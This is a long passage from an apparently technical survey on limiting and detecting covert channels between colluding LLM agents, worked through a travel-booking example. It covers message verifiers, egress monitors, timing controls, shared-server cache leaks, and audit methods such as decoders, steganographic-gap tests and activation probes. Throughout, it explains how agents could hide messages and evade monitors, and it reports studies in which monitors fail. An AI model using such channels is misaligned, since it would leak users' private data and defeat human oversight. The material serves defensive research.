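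A player can also signal by choosing when to quit, which under an earlier definition could convey roughly $\log_2 r$ bits in a game of $r$ rounds. Alwen and colleagues reduced this to one bit by having the mediator continue the game with dummy messages. The players learn at the end that somebody quit, but not who or when. A checking program could similarly report a rejected booking only to the user, so that the travel agent doesn't learn how many attempts failed.

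### Verifier-bound communication

Tailor combines many of these measures in a system for agents that may be colluding. An agent can propose any message, but the message becomes part of the conversation only if a small program, the verifier, accepts it. The verifier examines the text together with its metadata, tool calls, timing fields and any actions the agent takes in its environment. It first puts all of these into canonical form and then makes six checks:

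- The message refers to the current version of the policy.
- The random numbers come from the agreed public schedule.
- The message follows from the last accepted one, so nobody has altered or removed part of the conversation.
- The meaning of the message, written as a short structured record, fits the permitted schema.
- The remaining fields have the required order, precision and format.
- A cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation connects the message to the permitted inputs and the prescribed computation.

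If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message and returns a fixed reason code. Fixed rules produce the final text from the structured record, so the agent cannot choose the wording.

Tailor then bounds what the accepted messages can reveal. Let $S$ be the agents' hidden information, $E_1, \ldots, E_T$ the accepted messages, $A$ the information the task allows them to use, and $W$ the public random numbers. Let $Z_t$ be the meaning of message $t$, and $X_t$ everything in $A$, $W$ and the earlier messages. The bound is

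$$I(S; E_1, \ldots, E_T \mid A, W) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S; Z_t \mid X_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t$$

The first sum is leakage through meaning. Each $B_t$ is a declared budget for residual channels, such as timing, tool calls and effects on the environment. To prove the bound, Tailor divides the total leakage into one term per message. Everything in a message comes from the permitted information, the random numbers, its meaning or a residual channel, so the message cannot reveal more about $S$ than its meaning and the residual channels do together.

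The proof assumes that each residual channel stays within its budget. If an owner calculates 2.8 bits for the meaning of a booking and declares one bit for its timing, the bound is 3.8 bits. But the send time of a single booking in an eight-hour day can carry 14.8 bits, so the declared budget would be too small and the bound would be wrong. The owner has to justify each budget separately, by calculation or by blocking the channel.

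Canonicalisation removes the choice between different ways of writing the same plan, but colluding agents can still convey roughly $\log_2 M$ bits by choosing among $M$ valid plans. In the booking protocol, fixing the order of the fields removes 2.6 bits and leaves the 8.8 bits in their values. Reducing those 8.8 bits requires narrower limits on the task or a rule for choosing among valid plans.

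Tailor tested the system under strict, artificial conditions and with open models. Its main measure, decoder advantage, is how much more often a program identifies the hidden information than it would by always guessing the most likely answer. Under the strict conditions, the highest decoder advantage was 0.0000. An estimate of mutual information, which Tailor calls a proxy, reached 0.0636 bits. Such estimates tend to be too high when samples are small, but this one exceeds the 0.029 bits that would let a travel agent guess a yes-or-no diagnosis correctly 60% of the time, so an owner with a limit that strict could not rely on this test.

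The results with open models were weaker and depended on the task. The table covers five of the six kinds tested:

| Task | Decoder advantage, in percentage points | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 2.4 | 92.0% |
| Group decisions | 3.6 | 98.2% |
| Tool use | 13.1 | 60.1% |
| Negotiation | 34.5 | 84.2% |
| Planning | 34.5 | 67.0% |

Results for planning were poor on both measures, and tool use had the lowest completion rate. Tailor attributes this to these tasks having more valid plans and tool settings. Booking a trip involves both planning and tools, so the 0.0000 from the strict tests is a poor guide to how a booking assistant would perform.

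A separate comparison raises doubts about how much the proofs contribute. The decoder had an advantage of 31.5 points both when messages were unrestricted and when the system only recorded them for later audit. A fixed schema without proofs reduced the advantage to zero and raised the share of tasks completed exactly from 62.5% to 83.3%. Tailor argues that proofs provide stronger assurance against agents that adapt to the rules. In tests where an attacker searched for better strategies, the decoder's advantage stayed at or below five points, but the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, as much as a free choice among six options can carry.

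Proofs are also slow. With a proof for every message, the median time per turn was 27.53 seconds. When the system proved only about one message in six, the messages without a proof took 0.327 milliseconds. A traveller might accept a 28-second delay for one booking, but proofs would add more than four and a half minutes to a ten-message negotiation. The booking protocol probably doesn't need these proofs if the user's own checking program writes the final message, because that program doesn't have to verify how another program produced it. A travel company that doesn't trust the user's program might still want them.

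### A monitor for everything an agent sends

Many agents still have to write prose or send images. Metere designed a monitor for them in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint with ten available measures, most of which are stages that run in a fixed order. Each stage can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Canonicalisation comes first, so that later stages examine a standard form. Detection comes next, before other stages change the wording, because it has to estimate how much hidden information the original could have carried. Controls on timing and volume come last. If a stage fails while enforcing a rule, the monitor blocks the message.

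The monitor keeps a capacity budget for each destination. A scanner estimates how many bits a message might hide and deducts them from the budget, which refills at a set rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Because the budget refills, this method suits only secrets that expire. It also relies on the scanner's estimates, whereas a program that checks a restricted protocol can count the options exactly.

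Metere tested the monitor against fifteen encoders, programs that hide data in text, images or audio, or in the way an agent sends them. When every stage enforced its rules, the measured capacity fell to zero for fourteen encoders and to a stated limit for the other. By default, only the stages that do not affect what a reader sees enforce their rules, while the rest record what they would have done. This setting reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. The monitor detected the channels it left open in every trial but let their messages through.

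The default is cautious because the stronger stages can damage legitimate content, such as a formatted table. A restricted protocol has no such content, so its owner can enforce every rule from the start.

These results cover only encoders that Metere chose, and a different one might get through. Metere's company, Enclawed, also makes the reference implementation that produced the figures, so an independent test would be valuable. The text checkpoint does not inspect structured blocks or the metadata around a message, which need their own checkpoints. None of the stages can determine whether the assistant should have booked 12 March or 19 March, and canonicalisation must keep both dates because they mean different things.

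Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. In Alwen and colleagues' work, players can do the same by choosing whether to quit. Preventing this leak requires taking that choice away from the agent too, for example by having a program send the booking whenever the user confirms a request.

### The booking protocol after countermeasures

Suppose a user wants a hotel with at least four stars and can arrive on any of seven days. The table adds one measure at a time and shows how much the assistant could still convey through the contents of a single booking.

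| Measure added | Possible messages | Upper limit in bits | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the three fields in any order | 2,700 | 11.40 | None |
| Canonicalisation | 450 | 8.81 | None |
| Two rating bands instead of five ratings | 180 | 7.49 | Cannot insist on five stars |
| A program enforces the user's stated limits | 21 | 4.39 | Has to state the limits in advance |
| A standard room unless the user asks for another | 7 | 2.81 | Gets no upgrade on the assistant's judgement |
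| A rule or public draw picks the day | 1 | 0 | May miss a day that the assistant would have known was better |

In the last row, one bit remains if the assistant decides whether to send the booking. The table also leaves out the send time, which needs separate measures.

Canonicalisation is worth adopting in every case because it has no downside for the user. Enforcing the user's limits removes about 3.1 bits, the most of any measure that leaves the assistant some discretion, and also protects the user from ordinary mistakes. The last measure is harder to justify for someone who employs an assistant for its judgement. An assistant that knows about a user's back pain might sensibly avoid the day after a long flight, but a rule that ignores the medical file can't. If the rule used the file, the choice of day could reveal something about the file's contents.

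With all the measures in place, the user and the program determine the whole booking, as in Lampson's masking. Most owners will probably adopt only some of the measures and also limit the number of bookings. If an owner allows each travel agent to receive at most 20 bits about a user through booking contents, the protocol permits two bookings with canonicalisation alone, four if the program also uses the rating bands and enforces the user's limits, and seven if the standard room is also the default.

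The price rule has another drawback if the travel agent supplies the prices. The travel agent can make the program book a day that suits the company by pricing that day slightly lower, although this reveals nothing about the user. The program can prevent this manipulation by comparing several sellers or by choosing at random among days with nearly the same price.

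## Controlling timing and shared machines

Even if a program determines every field of a booking, the assistant may still choose when to send it, and over an eight-hour day that choice can carry 14.8 bits. Designers of secure computers faced the same problem. They blurred the clocks that programs could read, controlled when messages left, or separated the hardware that programs shared, while trying to keep their machines fast enough to use. Not all of these methods suit agents, because the travel agent runs on its own company's computer, with its own clock.

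### Fuzzy time

In 1991, Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation introduced fuzzy time, a set of techniques that reduce the accuracy of every clock a program can read. Hu developed it for the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer and was designed to meet the requirements of A1, the Orange Book's highest class. One of the channels that prompted the work used the memory bus, which connects processors to memory and slows down when several processors use it at once. Gray put this channel's rate at more than 1,000 bits per second in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*.

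A program can only detect the slowdown by comparing it with some clock, so the kernel makes accurate clocks unavailable:

1. It intercepts every event that a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal or the completion of a disk request.
2. It holds these events until the next tick of a "fuzzy clock", which ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds.
3. It rounds the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.
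4. It gives each processor a separate fuzzy clock, which makes it hard for a sender and a receiver to synchronise.

Hu reported that this reduced the bus channel to less than ten bits per second. According to another publication, which Gray quotes, the method used 5 to 6% of processor time. Gray objected to the figure of ten bits because the development team had obtained it by writing a sending program and a receiving program and measuring how fast they communicated. A better pair of programs might be faster, so a designer can't rely on the measured rate as an upper limit. Neither Hu nor Gray managed to calculate the true capacity. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, which changes to the scheduler could reduce or close.

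The 5 to 6% figure also leaves out some drawbacks. A disk request has to wait for one tick and the reply for another, and Gray found no analysis of how this affected response times. Programs that need accurate time may not work at all. The kernel also used so many random numbers that its designers accepted lower-quality ones, and anyone who could predict them would remove much of the protection. Gray proposed switching the bus at random between a secure mode and an ordinary one. A designer could then calculate the exact trade-off between the channel's capacity and the machine's speed, and could close the channel completely by keeping the bus in secure mode.

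*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revisits fuzzy time for cloud computing, where different customers' virtual machines share hardware. Fuzzy time could also help when two agents run on one machine that the designer controls. It cannot stop a travel agent elsewhere from seeing when a booking was sent.

### The Pump

Some systems need to send information in only one direction, for example from an unclassified computer to a secret one. The sender still needs acknowledgements, because otherwise it cannot tell whether to send a message again. But a receiver that controls when it acknowledges each message can use the delays to send information back. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, put a trusted device between the two:

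1. The sender passes each message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer with room for $n$ messages.
2. The Pump delivers the messages to the receiver separately and keeps the receiver's acknowledgements to itself.
3. It calculates how long the receiver has taken, on average, to acknowledge recent messages.
4. It acknowledges the sender's messages after random delays, which it adjusts so that the sender waits about as long on average as the receiver takes.

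The last step keeps the buffer from filling up. Once it is full, the sender has to wait for the receiver to remove a message, and can see the receiver's delays again. Kang and Moskowitz drew the random delays from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum, because with any fixed maximum a receiver could send a signal without error.

If an acknowledgement takes at least time $O$, and longer delays come in multiples of the shortest one, an ordinary link can leak up to $1/O$ bits per unit of time. Kang and Moskowitz give a limit of $1/(nO)$ for the Pump, where $n$ is the number of messages its buffer holds. With one-second acknowledgements and a buffer of 50 messages, the limit falls from 1 bit per second to 0.02, or 72 bits per hour. They considered three ways a receiver might try to signal, but for one of them they supported the limit with only a qualitative argument.

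The Pump barely reduces performance in honest use, because the sender could not have worked faster than the receiver for long anyway. A receiver that delays its acknowledgements to signal also slows its own link. The US Naval Research Laboratory later built the Pump, although *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) also reports difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

In the booking example, a Pump could handle the offers that the travel agent sends to the assistant. The travel agent would still learn that each offer had arrived, but it would learn much less about how quickly the assistant dealt with it. A Pump can't protect the bookings, because the travel agent is supposed to receive them.

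### Predictive mitigation

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, showed how to limit what a program's timing reveals without knowing anything about the program itself. A separate component, the mitigator, delays the program's outputs to fit a schedule. In a simple version:

1. The mitigator predicts that the program will produce one output per second.
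2. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the scheduled time.
3. If no output is ready at the scheduled time, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator doubles the interval from then on.

An observer who knows these rules can predict every release time except when a prediction will fail, so the timing reveals only when the failures happened. Failures must be rare, because each one doubles the time before the next can occur. Let $T$ be the running time, measured in units of the first interval. After $N$ failures, at least $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$ units have passed, so $N \leq \log_2(T+1)$. Each failure occurs at one of at most $T$ times or not at all, which allows at most $(T+1)^N$ patterns. The timing can therefore carry at most

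$$\log_2 (T+1)^N \leq \left(\log_2 (T+1)\right)^2$$

bits. With a first interval of one second, the limit is about 269 bits for a day and 620 bits for a year. A program that could freely choose whether to send something in each second could convey 86,400 bits in a day.

Askarov and colleagues report that their mitigators worked against some known timing attacks. The slowdown depends on the limit on leakage, which an owner can set at any level, and stricter limits reduce performance more. In the simple version above, five late outputs reduce the rate to one output every 32 seconds, and the rate does not rise again even if the program recovers. The simple version also treats a program with nothing to send as late, so it suits a steady stream of outputs better than occasional messages.

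The limit is of little use when there are only a few bookings. Over an eight-hour day it is about 219 bits, but the send times of ten bookings can carry only 126 bits even without a mitigator.

### Time protection in seL4

Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, so one program's activity can change how fast another runs. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that rules out storage channels through any part of the machine the kernel uses, but the proof doesn't cover timing. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) extended the kernel so that the activity of one security domain, a group of programs under the same restrictions, does not affect the speed of another. They did not try to hide the time from programs, which they consider infeasible outside extremely constrained settings.

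Their method divides whatever hardware it can between the domains and resets the rest:

1. When the system starts, a trusted program divides the memory so that each domain uses its own part of the larger caches.
2. It gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, because even a shared kernel leaves traces in the caches.
3. Apart from a timer, only devices that belong to the current domain may interrupt the processor.
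4. Whenever the processor switches to another domain, the kernel clears the small caches and other records that it cannot divide.
5. The kernel loads the little data that its copies still share, then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing about what the previous domain did.

The researchers wrote test programs that tried to communicate through each shared part, and estimated how many bits each signal carried. These are some of the results for an Intel processor:

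| Shared part | Bits per signal before | Bits per signal after |
|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4.0 | 0.0006 |
| Second-level cache | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Record of recent program branches | 1.0 | 0.0000 |
| Interrupts | 0.9 | 0.0005 |
| Kernel | 0.79 | 0.0006 |

The researchers' tool cannot distinguish values below 0.001 from zero. Only the second-level cache still leaked measurably, mainly because the processor keeps a record of which data it expects to need next, and the kernel had no practical way to clear it. The programs in the kernel test sent one signal every two milliseconds, so 0.05 bits per signal would amount to 25 bits per second, well above the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book considered acceptable. On an older Arm processor, the researchers found no evidence that the caches or branch records still leaked.

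The full method slowed a set of standard programs, each given half the cache, by an average of 3.4% on the Intel processor and 1.1% on the Arm processor, with worst cases of 11.1% and 7.1%. Clearing every cache at each switch would also have closed the second-level channel, but each switch would have taken 271 microseconds instead of 30.

Time protection does not cover two programs that run at the same time on different processor cores, because the cores share a memory bus that mainstream hardware cannot strictly divide. To prevent covert channels, Ge and colleagues had to assume that only one domain runs at a time. For public clouds, they aimed to stop only side channels. They also did not test graphics processors, which run most language models. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* project page, work stopped when the funding ran out and restarted in 2025. Time protection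 is a promising foundation for machines that host agents, but a protocol owner cannot yet assume that a provider offers it.

### A sending schedule for the booking assistant

A schedule for outgoing messages is easier to adopt, because the checking program already handles every booking and can hold it until a set time. The table shows how much information the send time of one booking can carry over an eight-hour day. The waiting times assume that the assistant is equally likely to finish at any moment of the day.

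| Release times | Upper limit in bits | Average added wait | Longest added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any second | 14.8 | None | None |
| Every minute | 8.9 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Every ten minutes | 5.6 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Every hour | 3.0 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| End of the day | 0 | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The first minute of delay is the most worthwhile, because it removes almost six bits and few travellers would notice it. After that, each tenfold increase in the interval also makes the wait ten times longer but removes only another 3.3 bits.

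Random delays do no better. If the program held each booking for a random time of up to an hour, the average delay would also be 30 minutes, and the send time could still carry about 3.2 bits. The delays also average out over many bookings, as other noise does.

The same half-hour delay gives much more protection if the owner counts it from the user's request. Suppose the user asks for a hotel at 10:07 and the program always releases the booking 30 minutes later, at 10:37. If the assistant finishes in five minutes, the program holds the booking for another 25, and if it finishes in 20, the program holds it for another ten. The travel agent sees the booking arrive at 10:37 either way. If the assistant misses the deadline, the program cancels the booking and tells only the user.

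The assistant's only choice about timing is whether to meet the deadline. With rating bands, the user's limits enforced and a free choice of room, it had 21 possible bookings. If it could send a booking at any second of the day, it would have 604,800 possibilities, or 19.2 bits. With the deadline it has 22, counting a missed deadline, or 4.5 bits. An owner who allows each travel agent 20 bits about a user, including timing, could therefore permit four bookings instead of one.

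The deadline has to be long enough for an honest assistant to meet. Four responses from the slowest model that Bian and colleagues measured, at its slowest, would take the whole half-hour. If the owner makes the deadline too short, an honest assistant will often miss it, and the misses may reveal which users have complicated records. The program should also limit repeated attempts, because each one gives the assistant another chance to signal by failing. The user has to start the clock without prompting, because an assistant that chooses when to send the user a reminder may influence when the request comes.

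A company that makes many bookings could send them in batches. If an assistant makes at most ten bookings a day and the program sends them all together at the end of the day, the send times carry no information, and the number of bookings can carry at most 3.5 bits. The average wait would be four hours, which may suit a company planning next year's conference but not a traveller who needs a room tonight. In all these cases, the room may sell out or its price may change during the wait.

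The program could also send dummy messages when there is no booking. These would hide the gap from someone watching the encrypted traffic, but not from the travel agent, which has to recognise them as dummies.

The assistant's connection to its own model provider needs separate protection. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a study of services that sent their answers one token, or short piece of text, per encrypted packet. The researchers reconstructed 29% of the responses from packet lengths alone. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* summarizes research that proposes padding the packets and sending several tokens together. Both measures use the same principle as the booking schedule, and they may have little downside here because an assistant doesn't need to see an answer appear word by word.

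### Separate servers and shared caches

A schedule controls only messages that pass through the checking program. EconoTimes' *Shared vLLM Server Let 354 Simulated Attacks Bypass an AI Monitor* (November 2026) reported research by Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa in which models on a shared inference server coordinated without a monitor detecting it. Information leaked when the server saved computing power by processing several requests together and by reusing stored work. Downing's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* (2026) reported that the server software, vLLM, already had fixes for both channels, but neither was on by default. A protocol owner therefore has to check which settings a server uses.

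The safest arrangement is to run agents that must not communicate on separate physical servers. This avoids the bus problem that time protection leaves open, and OpenAI's October 2026 tests of agents on shared hardware support the same precaution. Spreading two agents over many shared machines increases the leakage. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) points out that an attacker who shares several machines with a victim can multiply the leakage by the number of machines, and in a public cloud only has to buy the computing time.

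Separate servers are expensive because each group of agents needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, and nobody else can use that capacity at other times. For this reason, Ge and colleagues ruled out separate processors for public clouds. An owner can limit the expense by grouping agents according to what they may share. For example, all of one user's assistants could run together while the travel agent runs elsewhere. The owner must also check the other services that agents share, since the agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through a package service.

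Agents can still share a cache after the owner adds servers if the system sends each request to the server that already holds stored work for a prompt with the same beginning. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) tested this with two and four servers, each with its own cache, and found that an observer could still reliably detect another customer's long prompts. Sending requests to the servers in rotation made detection less likely but reduced the savings for honest users by the same factor. The owner should instead assign servers by customer or by group of agents.

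When agents must share a server, the owner can stop them from sharing stored work. *From Models to Services* cites an audit of 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. Eight reused stored prompts, and seven of those shared them across users, though providers may have changed their practice since. vLLM documentation from 2025, cited by Yan and Zhang, describes an option to attach a label called a cache salt to each request. Requests can reuse each other's stored work only if their labels match. An assistant that sends the same long instructions with every request still benefits from its own stored work, so the owner loses only the savings from sharing with other users.

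However, switching the option on may not be enough. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) found that the labels worked within a single server but failed when several servers also shared a store. None of the vLLM connectors it audited, which link a server to such a store, took account of the label. A server could therefore reuse one customer's stored work for a request with a different label or no label, and tests confirmed this with seven model families. An owner should test the whole installation with two labels, and repeat the test whenever the provider adds a cache or changes how it distributes requests.

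## Testing and auditing what remains

Suppose a protocol owner has adopted some of these measures and claims that a travel agent can learn at most 4.5 bits from each booking, including its timing. An auditor can look for a proof about what the protocol allows, which is the only evidence discussed here that can put an upper limit on the leak. The auditor can also look for a statistical estimate of how well someone could recover a secret from the logs, and for signs that agents are coordinating.

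A proof based on counting the possible messages holds for any agent, but only if the installed system matches the description. The auditor should therefore send the checking program invalid values, misordered fields and late messages to see what it releases, and compare the machines and services in use with the rows of the matrix. Pandey and colleagues ran one such check on the program that reduced incident reports to a route. In 57,344 comparisons, the receiver took the same action whether it read the original message or the reduced one.

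### Estimating a leak from logs

Tailor's measure, decoder advantage, can be written as follows for a decoder $d$ that guesses a secret $S$ from a message $C$:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[d(C) = S] - \max_s \Pr[S = s]$$

If half of all users have a certain condition and the decoder is right 60% of the time, its advantage is 10 percentage points. An auditor can also estimate the mutual information from the frequencies $\hat p$ in a log:

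$$\hat I = \sum_{s,c} \hat p(s,c) \log_2 \frac{\hat p(s,c)}{\hat p(s)\,\hat p(c)}$$

Both measures can mislead. Suppose the assistant and the travel agent have agreed that each of the 450 possible bookings means either "yes" or "no", and the assistant uses all 450 equally often. The travel agent then learns every diagnosis, an advantage of 50 points. The auditor doesn't know the convention but has a log of past bookings with the true diagnoses. The auditor's decoder looks up each booking in this log and guesses if the booking isn't there.

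| Bookings in the log | New bookings the decoder recognises | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 5 points |
| 200 | 36% | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 89% | 45 points |

If the auditor trains the decoder on 50 bookings and tests it on another 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The owner could truthfully report that the test found no significant leak even if the assistant was revealing every diagnosis.

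Estimated mutual information errs in the other direction on the same 50 bookings. Almost every booking appears only once, so each seems to determine the diagnosis, and the estimate would exceed 0.9 bits on average even for an honest assistant. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the diagnoses among the bookings, which breaks any real connection, and repeat the calculation. If the estimate hardly changes, the log provides no evidence of a leak. Even 10,000 bookings from an honest assistant would produce an estimate of about 0.03 bits, about the size of a leak that lets a travel agent guess a diagnosis correctly 60% of the time.

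A larger log doesn't help if the decoder looks for the wrong thing. For instance, the fields might reveal the diagnosis only in combination, while the decoder examines each one separately. One decoder used by Pandey and colleagues read an honest model's messages and identified a private yes-or-no fact correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A fuller analysis showed that those messages carried about 0.26 bits of information about the fact. Almost a fifth of them openly stated an administrative detail that the model had been told to withhold.

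A decoder that succeeds proves that a leak exists. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, a success rate of $a$ means a leak of at least $1 - h_2(a)$ bits. Another decoder may succeed where one fails, so Tailor's reported advantage of 0.0000 proves little about other decoders. Decoders therefore give a minimum for the leak, and counting the possible messages gives a maximum.

### The passive-monitoring study

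In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues also used their incident reports to test whether a monitor could detect a leak by reading messages. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote each report from one of 64 fictional records. The records included private administrative details, although the receiver needed only the route.

The researchers compared an honest sender with one that revealed a private yes-or-no fact through its wording. The receiver could recover the fact in all 8,192 test rounds. The dishonest sender's reports led to the correct route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender, so route accuracy gave no useful sign of the leak. A second dishonest sender, which kept the statistical pattern of its messages almost unchanged, revealed the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

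The table gives the chance that each monitor rates a dishonest sender's output as more suspicious than an honest sender's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor uses | First dishonest sender | Second dishonest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Characters in one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How predictable one message's wording is | 0.496 | 0.495 |
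| Knowledge of the first sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knowledge of the first sender's method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The private fact and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Monitors without inside knowledge did no better than guessing. Knowing the first sender's method helped, but only over many messages. When the monitor judged messages in groups of 16, which is more bookings than most travellers make in a year, it caught 56% of dishonest groups at a threshold that falsely accused 1.6% of honest ones.

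Only the monitor that knew the private fact behind each message caught both senders. Pandey and colleagues proved more generally that an auditor can know exactly how often each message occurs, how an honest sender behaves and how the receiver responds, and still be unable to determine how much the messages reveal. That knowledge is enough only if the task fixes either the honest message or the remaining private data. Otherwise the auditor needs a trusted record that pairs each message with the private data the sender had at the time. Even that record may fail to expose a sender that shares a fresh secret key with the receiver.

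The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and a program selected the dishonest sender's messages. It therefore shows what a compromised system could do, not what agents choose to do. The limit on what a passive auditor can determine does not depend on the model.

A result from cryptography extends this limit to whole conversations. In *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, two agents can hide a secret conversation inside an ordinary-looking one. An auditor with realistic computing power could not tell the visible conversation from an honest one, even if the auditor knew the agents' private contexts.

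### Comparing the recipient with an observer

An auditor who can't find a hidden message in the text may still see its effects. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, reason that agents hide information in order to use it, so a hidden message should help its recipient more than it helps an outsider. They compare the recipient with a trusted observer of similar ability who doesn't know the code. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is how much the message improves the recipient's performance on a chosen test, and $I_{\text{obs}}$ is how much it improves the observer's, the "steganographic gap" is

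$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{obs}}$$

For the booking protocol, the travel agent and the observer could each try to guess the user's diagnosis. Suppose both are right half the time without seeing the booking. If seeing it raises the travel agent's success to 90% and the observer's to 52%, the gap between their improvements is 40 − 2 = 38 percentage points. The measure depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than its length, so a single important bit can produce a large gap.

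Anwar and colleagues tested the idea on models' written reasoning, treating each model as both sender and recipient. In one experiment they trained models to reason about coin flips in code words. When the observer knew none of the code, the gap was 92% of the recipient's improvement. It fell to 29% when the observer had learned part of the code, and to about zero when the observer was the same model. Giving the observer more time to reason also narrowed the gap.

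The method works only if the auditor can show both parties the same message, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effects during the test. Bookings are easy to replay, but the travel company would have to make its agent available. The agent could also pretend not to understand the message, or wait months before using the information.

Information can leak even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model's summaries of loan applications gave away the decision through their positive or negative tone. An outside model could read the tone equally well, and both predicted about 88% of decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap. A booking that made a diagnosis obvious to everyone would produce the same result. An auditor therefore needs to look at the observer's success as well as the gap. A positive gap may also mean only that the observer is less capable,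 so it is worth trying several observers.

### Looking inside the models

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group in five ways, such as taking the highest score or comparing the top two with the rest.

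The training tasks were 50 committee decisions, each made by four agents. In the collusion runs, two agents had a private channel for planning and instructions to steer the vote secretly. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. They also used a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and secretly tips off a teammate through ordinary table talk.

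The table shows the best and worst of the five methods for each model, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before.

| Model | Six other tasks, best | Six other tasks, worst | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six tasks) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

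The blackjack results are impressive because reading the conversation did not help detect collusion. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. But no method was consistently the best, so an auditor who has to choose one in advance may not choose the one that performs best.

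An auditor would also do worse in practice than the scores suggest. On the six other tasks, with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding runs. Those tasks included just 36 honest runs, which is too few to establish such a threshold, because even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

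The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used an existing experiment in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from checking it properly. They classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and the agents explicitly mentioned colluding in only two of those rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding.

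Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, explain part of the difficulty. In the original training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused to collude. A probe trained by the published method could not tell these agents from colluders, scoring 0.46. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

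They also found that a rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.99 after a committee has voted, but detects nothing before the vote. The activations seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. A probe trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely still scored 0.73 without the instruction. In normal use, before the vote, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

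For a booking protocol, access is a bigger obstacle than accuracy, because the method needs the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs all its own agents on open models can record them, and a model's developer can record those of its own models. A traveller can't access the activations of the travel company's agent, and an outside auditor needs the company's permission to do so.

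### Why limits come before detection

Other detectors look for coordination from outside. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) compares several. One looks for statistical links between messages but adapts only to a fixed family of codes, so it does worse against agents that switch to another kind of code or signal through tools and timing. Another, Colosseum, measures how far agents' decisions fall short of what would have served the group. It works well when coordination visibly distorts the outcome, but less well when a slow channel barely changes it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the best detector for one known code does not generalize to arbitrary codes.

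The main reason to limit free choice first is that a limit on the possible messages applies whatever method the agents use, while a detector has to suit that method. When Pandey and colleagues reduced each incident report to its route, the first sender's decoder recovered the private fact 49.95% of the time, down from 100%. Limits also avoid the delay between a leak and an alert.

Detection is still necessary where agents must be free to choose, as sellers must be when setting prices. Monitoring also catches ordinary oversharing, faulty settings and careless coordination, such as the readable messages on the July 2026 board.

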